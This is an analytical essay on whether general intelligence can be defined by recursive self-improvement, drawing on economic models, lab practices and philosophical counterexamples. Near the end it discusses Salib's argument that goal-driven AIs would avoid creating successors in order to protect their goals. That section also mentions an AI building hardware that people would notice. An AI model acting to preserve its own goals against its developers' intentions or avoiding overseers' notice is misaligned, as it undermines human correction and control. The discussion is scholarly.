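Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because new ideas in most industries become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies economists' methods to AI. In the paper, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the capability of AI systems. Doubling A halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model.

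Their main quantity is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They ask how much faster A improves when A itself is 1% higher and people add no more researchers or chips. There are two effects to add together:

E = (direct effect of A on the pace of research) + (effect of C on the pace of research) × (effect of A on C)

The direct effect includes discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. The other term is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. If E is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If E is below 1, the growth rate falls, which Cunningham and colleagues call "fizzling out".

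Self-improvement can fizzle out without hitting a ceiling. Suppose E stays at 0.5 and A starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 100% a year. After two years A is 4 and the growth rate is 50%. After 18 years A is 100 and the growth rate is 10%. The growth rate keeps falling, but A eventually passes any number you choose. A system like this could still meet the open-ended version, provided its other abilities rose as well.

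Self-improvement can stall because some algorithms have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI may also speed up only part of the work, as AlphaEvolve did with one routine in Gemini's training. If training involves two processes that use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double the overall efficiency until it learns to improve the other.

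A shortage of computing power can also put a ceiling on capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, so better algorithms would not help further until computing power increased.

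Research also needs computing power for experiments. AI researchers could make progress on a fixed number of chips if clever thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise they will spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine whether it can, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but their two models gave conflicting answers.

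Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI is to sustaining the pace of its own progress. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. For AI alone to keep up that pace, each tripling of efficiency would have to make research about three times as productive. A tripling of efficiency is worth about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they calculate that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was too high.

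By this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but it seems to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these and couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

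Even if algorithmic progress accelerates, it might not lead to general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version of their model with two kinds of capability, a narrow kind that helps with AI research and a broad kind that is useful in the wider economy. Of the two, only the narrow kind affects whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating. An AI system could therefore keep improving at tasks with clear scores, such as coding and mathematics, while its other abilities improved slowly. They add that narrow progress might also improve broad capabilities, for instance if the system discovered an algorithm that learns new subjects from very few examples.

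### When the ratio changes along the way

The ceiling arithmetic kept r constant, but in practice it would change. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a model in which it does. It borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for the average number of people that each infected person infects. The formula is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements amplify one another from one generation to the next. If it is below 1, their effects die away.

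In Burtsev's main example, ability x runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current approach to AI, with σ = 2/(1 − x). He places general intelligence at 0.5, purely for illustration. If χa is 3, R starts at 1.5, so improvements amplify one another. When x reaches one-third, σ has risen to 3 and R has fallen to 1, which ends the self-amplifying period before the system becomes generally intelligent. At 0.5, R is 0.75. Ordinary research may still get the system to general intelligence, and a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start the process again.

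Burtsev says that self-amplifying improvement begins when R passes 1, "not when it reaches a particular level of intelligence". If this is right, it counts against using the recursive version of the definition to mark a level of intelligence. A mediocre AI could have an R above 1 in a laboratory that tests and adopts its ideas quickly, while a much better one could have an R below 1 because its ideas spend months in review.

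In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives less mathematical reasons why the gains might shrink. He accepts that models now help to improve themselves but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He argues that AI is good at raising a single score, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. People also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

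Lambert's other reason is that adding more AI agents helps less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few could find useful work for 300 every day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a job gets when computers work on it in parallel. If 90% of a job can be shared out and 10% can't, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred workers finish it about 9.2 times as fast, and even 10,000 finish it slightly less than ten times as fast.

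*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. Several prominent researchers had remarked that agents were picking only the low-hanging fruit. In this comparison, how soon the gains run out depends on how high the robot can reach, meaning how difficult an improvement the agent can make, and on whether any of the apples help it build a ladder, meaning whether some improvements help the agent make harder ones.

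Lambert's forecast may prove too cautious, especially as agents choose more of the experiments. He also says that lossy self-improvement could still produce AI that can replace most remote workers, which many people would call AGI. Self-improvement can therefore run into diminishing returns either before a system becomes general or long afterwards.

### Perhaps five rounds are enough

In an online discussion of how far self-improvement could go, one reader compared it to an amplifier that feeds its output back into its input. The voltage rises until it reaches the voltage of the power supply. Similarly, a self-improving AI would stop improving when it ran out of computing power, or when it had mastered every task its makers used to score it.

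Another reader agreed that self-improvement must have a limit but didn't think the limit mattered much. A system that can write a better successor is probably already better than top humans at a wide range of tasks. Even if the process stopped after five rounds, those rounds might achieve several years' worth of human research in much less time.

The two readers meant different things by "writing a successor". The sceptic pointed out that a program can describe a neural network's components and connections with a long number. Anything that can output a number can therefore propose a design, though usually a bad one, and a simple learning program could search for designs that score well. The other reader meant everything that human engineers do, including inventing harder tasks when a model has mastered the old ones. A system that could do that wouldn't stop just because it had reached the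 top score on a test.

In the sceptic's sense of self-improvement, a narrow program could write a better successor, and it would stop when its tests ran out. In the broader sense, the reply is persuasive, because it's hard to imagine a system doing an AI engineer's whole job without being able to learn many other things. But such a system is already broad before it writes its first successor. If it starts at 160 on the earlier scale, with gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, it will level off at 180 and be generally intelligent throughout. Self-improvement is good evidence of general intelligence here, but the system would have been just as general without the five rounds of changes to its own code.

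### What ceilings do to each version

The weak version requires only one improvement, so the system that levels off at 120 meets it after the first round, even though it never becomes generally intelligent. The recursive version fails for a similar reason, since a system can become a better researcher in every round and still level off below 150. A defender could require the recursion to continue until the system is generally intelligent. That would exclude every system that stalls too early, but it would make the definition circular.

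The open-ended version avoids these counterexamples because it rules out ceilings. But it is still hard to verify, and a record of past gains can even mislead a tester. A third system might also start at 100 but have gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. After seven rounds it has reached only 125.9, while the system with r at 0.9 has reached 152.2. A tester would surely pick the faster one as the system that can improve without limit. But the faster system will never get past 200, while the slower one will pass 150 in its 83rd round and 200 in its 12,367th, and will keep improving without limit.

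Real records would be even harder to interpret. Burtsev points out that a company can make rapid progress just by adding researchers and chips, even when R is below 1, and that a loop with R slightly above 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time. A tester applying the open-ended version would need to know why the gains were happening and what might eventually stop them, which a graph of past scores can't show.

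## Teams, and machines that outperform the people who built them

A rising score also doesn't show who raised it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The people at DeepMind who built it would have had almost no chance against Lee, and building it didn't make them better players. Counting the building of a successor as self-improvement could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that they had improved themselves. It could also suggest that a machine that outperforms its makers must be generally intelligent, but AlphaGo could play only Go.

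### Products and successors

A crane can lift more than the engineers who designed it, but building it didn't make them stronger. A defender of the definition therefore has to explain when a product counts as its maker's successor. A reasonable rule is that a successor must be able to take over its maker's work, including building the next version. The faster compiler qualifies because it can do everything the slower one did, but AlphaGo doesn't, because it can't write a program that plays Go.

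A year later DeepMind had a much stronger version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, mentions the rapid progress in Go as a gain that involved nothing its author would "remotely consider as seed AI". AlphaGo Zero improved by playing itself, but people had designed its network, search and training procedure, and it couldn't redesign any of them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had already pointed out that chess programs beat people by a method that doesn't carry over to other human abilities.

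Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that comparisons with people make it easy to confuse learning with competence. In a person, the same brain learns chemistry and applies it. But AI developers routinely use a learning algorithm to produce a system that doesn't contain that algorithm. Drexler imagines a scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves problems brilliantly. We would still call the scientist intelligent, and a released AI model can be in much the same position.

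Self-driving cars show how hard it can be to say what is doing the improving. A fleet may collect data from millions of miles of driving a day. A development centre uses the data to train a better version of the driving software, then sends it to every car. Each car then drives better without having improved itself, and the development centre that improved it doesn't need to be able to drive.

### Ten specialists

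Suppose that building a better AI system takes ten kinds of work:

- collecting data
- cleaning the data
- designing the network
- writing the training code
- designing chips
- running the training
- finding faults
- devising tests
- interpreting the results
- choosing what to try next

Ten specialists can each do one of these jobs and none of the others. Together they build a system that does all ten jobs better than they do. The team passes the test because it has produced a successor. Every member fails, because none of them could have built the system alone.

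The test can even favour narrow workers over a versatile one. Suppose all ten jobs have to go right, and each specialist succeeds 95% of the time. If the jobs succeed or fail independently, the team succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A versatile person who does all ten jobs alone, and succeeds at each 80% of the time, gets them all right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

These specialists are people, so they could presumably learn one another's jobs. If ten narrow programs replaced them, each doing its one job equally well but unable to learn anything new, the team would still build the same system and still pass.

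Whether this team is generally intelligent depends on the range of subjects its programs can handle. If the first program collects only records of Go games and the eighth devises only Go tests, the team can build only Go systems. The team is then narrow, yet it meets the recursive version of the definition if each successor is also better at building Go systems. If the programs can collect data and devise tests on any subject, the team could build a system that can answer questions about tax law, and it would be reasonable to call the team general. But devising a fair test of tax law requires some knowledge of tax law, so at least one of the programs would no longer seem narrow. The designers could avoid this by using a separate test-writing program for each subject, but the team would then be very large.

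The example weakens the earlier reply that improving AI requires many skills. It may well require them, but one system doesn't need to have them all. However, if a new method of building AI requires an eleventh kind of work, someone on the human team can learn it, while the team of programs will stall unless somebody adds another program. The team of programs is therefore more likely to reach a limit, and the open-ended version of the definition would exclude it if it did.

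### Hall's argument from the scientific community

The scientific community is a real example of a team whose members can't do the whole job alone. Hall uses it as his main argument that universality, meaning unlimited self-improvement, is possible. A person stores new long-term memories slowly, can probably hold only so many, and eventually ages and dies. The community as a whole doesn't have these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it could learn in the long run.

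The prevailing theories restrict what scientists can see at any given time, but scientists have repeatedly replaced those theories over the centuries. They have also developed ideas foreign to the environment in which human brains evolved. For example, people had to override their inborn sense of up, down and solid ground to understand planets moving through space.

Hall then reasons that anyone who can build one machine with human-level intelligence can build a machine that emulates the scientific community. Human-level intelligence would therefore be enough for universality, as long as there was a community of such intelligences.

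A single human-level machine might not be enough for unlimited self-improvement. Hall suspects that the average person falls just below universality, and he estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. Even a brilliant individual with unlimited time might become too set in their ways to make the next discovery. Hall notes that progress often needs someone who rejects a field's orthodoxy, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift. He concludes that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, "and there must be a community of them", before self-improvement can compound without limit.

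Hall expected this requirement to slow any takeoff. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That now looks wrong, since language models became good at programming early on, but his point about communities doesn't depend on that prediction.

The argument has a gap where it moves from one machine to a community. A thousand copies of one model have had the same training, so they may share the same blind spots. Wegener was valuable to geology partly because he was a meteorologist who saw it from outside. An artificial scientific community would probably need its members to be varied as well as numerous. The claim that science has no upper bound is also an extrapolation from a few centuries of progress.

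If Hall is right, though, the open-ended version has the odd result that science as a whole is generally intelligent while an individual scientist may not be.

A group can also become more capable when none of its members do. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on *From AGI to ASI*, describes a thousand human-level AIs whose number grows tenfold every year. After five years there are 100 million, and together they count as a superintelligence, even if the underlying model stays at human level. Like buying more memory chips in Yampolskiy's example, this growth is recursive only if the larger group is also better at improving AI.

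### Civilisation and its tools

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet extended the team to include all of civilisation. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says a brain is one part of a system that also includes the body, its surroundings, other people and culture. He places most human intelligence outside the brain, in civilisation, and describes individual brains as modules in a system that is "already self-improving, and has been for a long time".

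Chollet also argued that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, a claim that Mind Matters (2018) quotes. He expects civilisation and AI to keep raising human intelligence, but at a linear pace. MIRI answers that, from the standpoint of 1517, the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic. That supports the claim that civilisation can improve enormously, but it doesn't show that any individual mind can.

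*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. In these terms, most of what improved between 1517 and 2017 was techne. A definition based on self-improvement would then apply to civilisation and its techne rather than to the people whose intelligence it was supposed to describe. Chollet could accept this more easily than a defender of the definition, because he denies in his essay that general intelligence exists.

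A company makes a more manageable example than a civilisation. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel:

1. Teams of people and computers design a faster chip.
2. Intel puts faster chips into the computers that its designers use.
3. Those computers run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the design work.
4. The teams use them to design the next chip.

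Intel meets the recursive version of the definition, because each chip helps it design a better one. It also does what Yampolskiy asked for, since it engineers faster hardware instead of buying more of the same. Yet Naam observes that Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, as happened at Google and most other big technology companies.

Vinding adds that companies like Intel contribute only modestly to the world economy but depend on it entirely. New tools come from a huge collection of older tools, and human ingenuity is just one part of that collection, though it plays many roles. If a million times as many agents suddenly began writing better software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon limit progress. Vinding therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

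This is a serious problem for the open-ended version, which excludes outside help. Intel needs electricity, raw materials and manufacturing equipment. Including its suppliers in the system doesn't solve the problem, because they have suppliers too. Under a strict rule, the system may have to include most of the world economy. A defender can reasonably treat electricity as part of the environment, as the earlier LessWrong discussion did, but then needs a principle for deciding what other help counts as part of the environment.

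### Drexler's AI services

Drexler describes how AI could improve in a similarly distributed way. He divides AI research into tasks such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely connected, and "none requires universal competence". AI systems could take them over one at a time. A better chip speeds up the search for network designs, and that search may produce a better system for designing chips. This cycle could continue without any single system rewriting itself.

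Drexler writes that in this model there is "no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement. Sometimes a process produces new code that automatically replaces the old. People may call this self-modification if they find it convenient to treat the process as internal to the system, but that depends partly on where they choose to draw the system's boundary.

Drexler's account of general intelligence is otherwise close to the definition. Like the bootstrapping argument, it requires "an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities". But for Drexler, developing a capability means building a system that has it, so the builder doesn't have to change. On his account, a coordinated pool of AI services would be generally intelligent if its services could together do theoretical physics and biomedical research, hold conversations, and design spacecraft and new AI systems.

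A pool of services might be able to build a competent system for any new task but never a better builder than itself. It would be general under Drexler's account but not under the recursive version of the definition. Drexler's classification seems better, because a client could bring the pool a problem from any domain and get a solution. The argument for the definition depends mostly on the ability to develop new skills, which can exist without recursive self-improvement.

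Drexler's model also has a practical gap, which he acknowledges. He expected that people would have to define new search spaces and supply fundamental innovations for some time. A pool that can search only the spaces people define isn't yet the fully general service he describes.

### Can a group be generally intelligent?

The natural reply to all these examples is that the definition can apply to groups. Yudkowsky writes about a self-improving "agency" rather than an "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, and he counts firms among the agencies that try to increase their returns on investment. A group can have an ability that its members lack, as when an orchestra performs a symphony that no violinist could perform alone.

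The drawback is that a company may be generally intelligent while its employees aren't. If the definition applies to both companies and people, each of the ten specialists fails it. If it applies only to groups, it can't be used to classify an individual AI model, which is what most people want a definition of AGI for. Counting members as generally intelligent because their group is would be worse, since a program that only cleans data would qualify whenever it was part of a successful team.

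In the example, a defender could not identify the important members by removing them one at a time, because the team fails without any one of its ten members. The test gives the same result for all ten members and for the power supply.

An example from Yudkowsky makes the difficulty clearer, though he uses it to explain returns on investment and warns against treating it as an argument by analogy. In 1942, physicists in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, which could split more atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows only if k is above 1, as with Burtsev's R. Enrico Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. After the physicists added layer 57 and pulled out a control rod, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled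 every two minutes.

The pile's ability to sustain a reaction came from the arrangement of its bricks. No brick could sustain a reaction alone, and layer 57 didn't need a special kind of brick. Self-improvement may often depend on an arrangement in the same way, but general intelligence doesn't seem to. A specialist who resigns from the team can no longer help to build a successor, but can still learn Portuguese or tax law as well as before.

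The same problem would arise for machines. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios for an intelligence explosion, many AIs trade discoveries, and almost all the pressure to improve any one of them comes from the wider economy of AIs or from published research. He compares this to China's economy, which was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because China could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. No single AI could take off alone. Suppose, though, that each could learn any subject faster than any human. Under the open-ended version, their economy would be generally intelligent but none of the AIs would be, which is surely the wrong result.

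### Who builds the next model in 2026?

The leading AI laboratories are also teams, but a few broad models do many of the jobs, unlike in the team of ten narrow programs. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes, and Claude agents run experiments. Engineers direct and review the work, and people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

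In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress as the share of a gap closed, between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

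The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In the ten-specialist example, the agents would have done most of the jobs, but people would still have chosen what to work on and designed the test.

Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often correct a researcher's mistakes, but it doesn't yet match good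 human judgement.

Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

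AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, but the two accounts may also use different standards. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to claim that the loop runs on its own. By this standard, a laboratory can have recursive self-improvement even if people take part in nearly every change.

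The companies' figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of merged code that Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes in which a person took part. Both could be true of the same company, for example if Claude wrote all the code for 100 changes and people steered 88 of them.

OpenAI counts 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every day of human labour. Agents therefore supplied about 76% of the total, but that doesn't show how much of the success depended on the 24% that humans supplied. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher also implies that it doesn't think it has one yet.

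### What is the "self"?

Anthropic writes that future versions of Claude might be "continuously improved by Claude itself". Here "Claude" refers to both the model that does the work and the model that results from it. The two have different weights, and the old model doesn't change when the company trains the new one. Only the series of models improves, and whether it improves itself depends on what else counts as part of the "self".

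| What counts as the "self" | Does it build its own successor? |
|---|---|
| One copy of Claude | No. It does some of the tasks. |
| All the copies working at Anthropic | Not yet. They do much of the work, but people set its direction and judge the results. |
| The copies and Anthropic's staff | Yes, with chips and electricity from outside. |
| The copies, the staff and their suppliers | Yes, but this "self" includes a large part of the economy. |

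The same choices arise at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In all three companies, the smallest "self" that clearly builds its own successor includes the staff.

A company of this kind can meet the recursive version, but that shows little about its AI. Anthropic's staff built the first Claude between 2021 and 2023, when they still wrote their code and documents by hand. If they had used what they learned to build a better model, and become better researchers in the process, the company would have met the recursive version even if Claude had written no code.

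To learn about the AI itself, a tester would have to remove the people and see whether the models could still produce a better successor with the same hardware. It would also be useful to remove the AI and see how much progress slowed. If Google DeepMind's October account is right, its staff might have progressed almost as fast without the AI, though most of the work would have stopped without them.

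The first experiment may become harder to run as models improve. Faisal reports that Google intends never to give up human oversight completely. Suppose two companies have identical models, but only one requires a person to approve every change. If the definition depends on what a model actually does without help, only the other company's model can qualify. A defender of the definition would do better to ask what the model could do without human involvement.

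Drexler distinguishes between human participation, guidance and monitoring, and argues that guidance and monitoring can take place outside the central research loop. A tester could therefore let people watch the process and stop it without counting them as part of the "self". But the line between monitoring and helping isn't always clear. If a reviewer rejects a dangerous change that would also have made the next model worse, the reviewer has both monitored the process and helped to improve the model.

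## General minds that do not improve themselves

If we ask what a model could do without its human reviewers, we can ask the same about the reviewers. They are generally intelligent if anything is, but none of them has redesigned their own brain. If self-improvement means changing the machinery that does the learning, general intelligence doesn't require it, and every version of the definition fails.

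We can call people generally intelligent without appealing to self-improvement. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. People have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors never had to do either. The online essay *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* gives this example and recommends judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. A tester can judge this without asking whether the mind improves itself, so people are a clear counterexample to defining general intelligence as self-improvement.

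Having children doesn't solve the problem. Producing a better successor counts as self-improvement, and some parents have a child who outdoes them at everything, but by the same standard a mouse improves itself when it has a pup that learns mazes faster than it did.

### Study, writing and tools

A defender can reply that people improve themselves all the time by studying. The same essay describes two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Beth can therefore also find places she has never visited and avoid traffic at rush hour. If Alice studies the map, she changes herself and gets better at finding her way, which meets the weak version. Learning to read meets the recursive version, because a person who can read learns many other things faster.

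Many animals also learn. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, though this doesn't imply that they could reason flexibly about anything else. A pigeon that gets better at sorting has changed its own brain and raised its score. Researchers trained it, but the weak version allows outside help, such as the help students get from teachers.

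A simple program can do the same. Suppose it estimates the average journey time on a bus route by taking the mean of the trips so far, and single trips typically differ from the true average by 6 minutes. After n trips the estimate is typically off by 6/√n minutes, which is 6 minutes after one trip, 3 after four and 1 after 36. The program keeps getting better at this task but will never do any other. If study counts as self-improvement, both the pigeon and this program are generally intelligent under the weak version.

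The recursive version excludes the program, because its estimates don't make it better at estimating. Nearly everyone would qualify, since nearly everyone learns something that helps them learn. But the optimisers that trained one another also qualify, and they can only train neural networks.

Studying doesn't help people meet the open-ended version of the definition. However hard they practise, they can't play chess as well as the best programs within the time limits of a game. They can write a chess program, but the program is a product, like AlphaGo, rather than a successor. A defender who counts tools as part of the person who uses them must accept that people become less intelligent when they leave their calculators at home.

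### What access should the definition assume?

Perhaps people have the ability to improve themselves and only lack access to their own workings. Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is all-or-nothing, said something like this in the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A commenter asked whether any humans have this property and, if so, why an AI that acquired it wouldn't be like them, and so generally unable to take over the world. Ruthenis answered that nearly all humans have it, but that they aren't superintelligent because their brains have limited computing power and because the general part of the mind can't freely rewrite the rest, such as the instincts.

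The commenter pointed out that a newly general AI would be in the same position. The models of the time couldn't get more computing power or retrain themselves unless people arranged it, and most humans in a model's place couldn't have either. Ruthenis expected that continued training would give the general part of a model more control over the rest. When the commenter asked how that could happen with existing designs, Ruthenis said that an AGI would more or less need some ability to reprogram itself while running.

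This comes close to saying that self-improvement is necessary, but the reprogramming could be very mild. In one form the two discussed, a model writes text that then controls what it does next. A person who writes a shopping list does much the same. The effect may vanish when the task ends, so it needn't be self-improvement in the sense the definition requires.

The commenter's point also applies to the definition. If failure to self-improve doesn't count against people because they lack the access to do it, the same is true of any AI that can't edit its own weights. A tester who sees no self-improvement then can't tell whether the person or the AI is generally intelligent. The definition therefore has to specify how much access it assumes.

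If the definition assumes only the access that a system already has, people don't meet it, and whether a model does can depend on a file permission. The same weights would count as generally intelligent on a server that let the model overwrite them, but not on one that didn't.

The definition could instead assume that a mind has full access to its own workings. A person could then adjust any connection in their brain but wouldn't know which ones to adjust. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin notes that people don't understand how they do intelligent things, because neurobiology is so hard. A bright six-year-old can learn almost anything, but with full access to her own brain she would probably damage it. Full access would also let narrow programs improve themselves. A checkers program could change one number in its code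 at random, play a thousand games and keep the change if it won more often.

A more generous test would give a person long training in neuroscience, a century to work in and spare copies of their brain to experiment on. They might well improve themselves, but this only tests whether they can learn to do research in one field. A generally intelligent mind has a good chance of passing because it can learn most fields. General intelligence therefore explains the self-improvement, when the definition was supposed to explain general intelligence in terms of self-improvement. Some general minds might still fail, because the research is too hard for them or because their brains have little room for improvement.

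The remaining option is to deny that people are generally intelligent. An online reference article on general intelligence mentions the view that self-programming minds deserve the term and human brains don't. A footnote calls this conceptually possible but adds that the belief "has not been observed in the wild". The view is consistent, but the term was originally meant to describe people's ability to learn so many unrelated things.

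### Able but unwilling

A mind might also have the ability and the access it needs to improve itself, but decide not to. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs would have good reason to make that choice, because a more capable successor could threaten them just as a more capable AI could threaten people.

His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. During training it got rewards for bending metal into the right shape, so it came to value bending metal, which isn't quite the same as making paper clips. Suppose it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. By the designers' measure this is an improvement, since there are more paper clips. But the successor now competes with the original for metal and is better at getting it.

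Something similar happened when researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which required a key, and rewarded it only for opening them. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys.

An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate successor wouldn't protect its goals, because the new training could change them too. Exact copies would start with the same goals, but if each copy values "the metal that I bend", it would compete with the original and the other copies. Salib considers faster hardware a safer choice, though the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

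Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its goals (alignment). Salib works through all six orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, stops when it recognises the risk, and resumes once it can align a successor |
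| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can |

He thinks the third row is most likely. An AI has to recognise the risk before it can solve alignment, and recognising the risk seems to require only some of the skills needed for self-improvement. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get their way.

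An AI in that position could improve itself but doesn't. If general intelligence requires a system to actually improve itself, this AI isn't generally intelligent, while a more reckless one with the same abilities is. That is clearly wrong, because someone who could learn Portuguese but decides not to bother still has the ability to learn. The definition should therefore require only that a system could improve itself if it tried, and Salib's AI meets that requirement.

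This answers the counterexample but makes the definition harder to apply. A tester who sees no self-improvement can't tell whether the system is unable or unwilling to improve itself. Asking it to improve an unrelated model might not help, because by Salib's argument it also has reason to avoid creating a more capable system whose goals it can't control.

In 2026 AI agents do much of the work on their successors when people ask them to, which suggests that unwillingness isn't the main reason current models still need people to steer the research. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which concerns AIs that have goals of their own and understand what they stand to lose.

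### A mind with nothing left to improve

AIXI, the theoretical design with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, is the limiting case. For every agent π,

Υ(π) ≤ Υ(AIXI)

AIXI can't improve itself on this measure because no successor can score higher. It is already as good as possible at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, so it fails even the weak version of the definition.

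The result looks just as odd for a system that improves in stages until it can improve no further. Suppose it improves itself for years until only one improvement is left. It meets the weak version before it makes that improvement and stops meeting it afterwards, although it is then more capable than ever.

A defender can fairly object that nobody could build AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter himself calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's next action, but in general nobody could tell when the guesses had settled.

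According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an agent can do well on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence by memorising what AIXI would do for the first k steps, as long as later rewards count for very little. Suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. The rewards after step 44 then make up less than 1% of the total, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. An agent with a list of AIXI's responses to everything that could happen in those 44 steps would score within 0.01 of the maximum. The list would be finite, though impossibly long in practice, and the agent would never change.

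Maudlin thinks a large enough look-up table could handle any task that a machine performs through a keyboard, and that nobody would call it intelligent. If he is right, the table is a better counterexample to Υ than to the self-improvement definition. AIXI, for its part, gets the highest Υ score only if it uses the same reference computer as the test. People are a much stronger counterexample to the self-improvement definition than either AIXI or the table.

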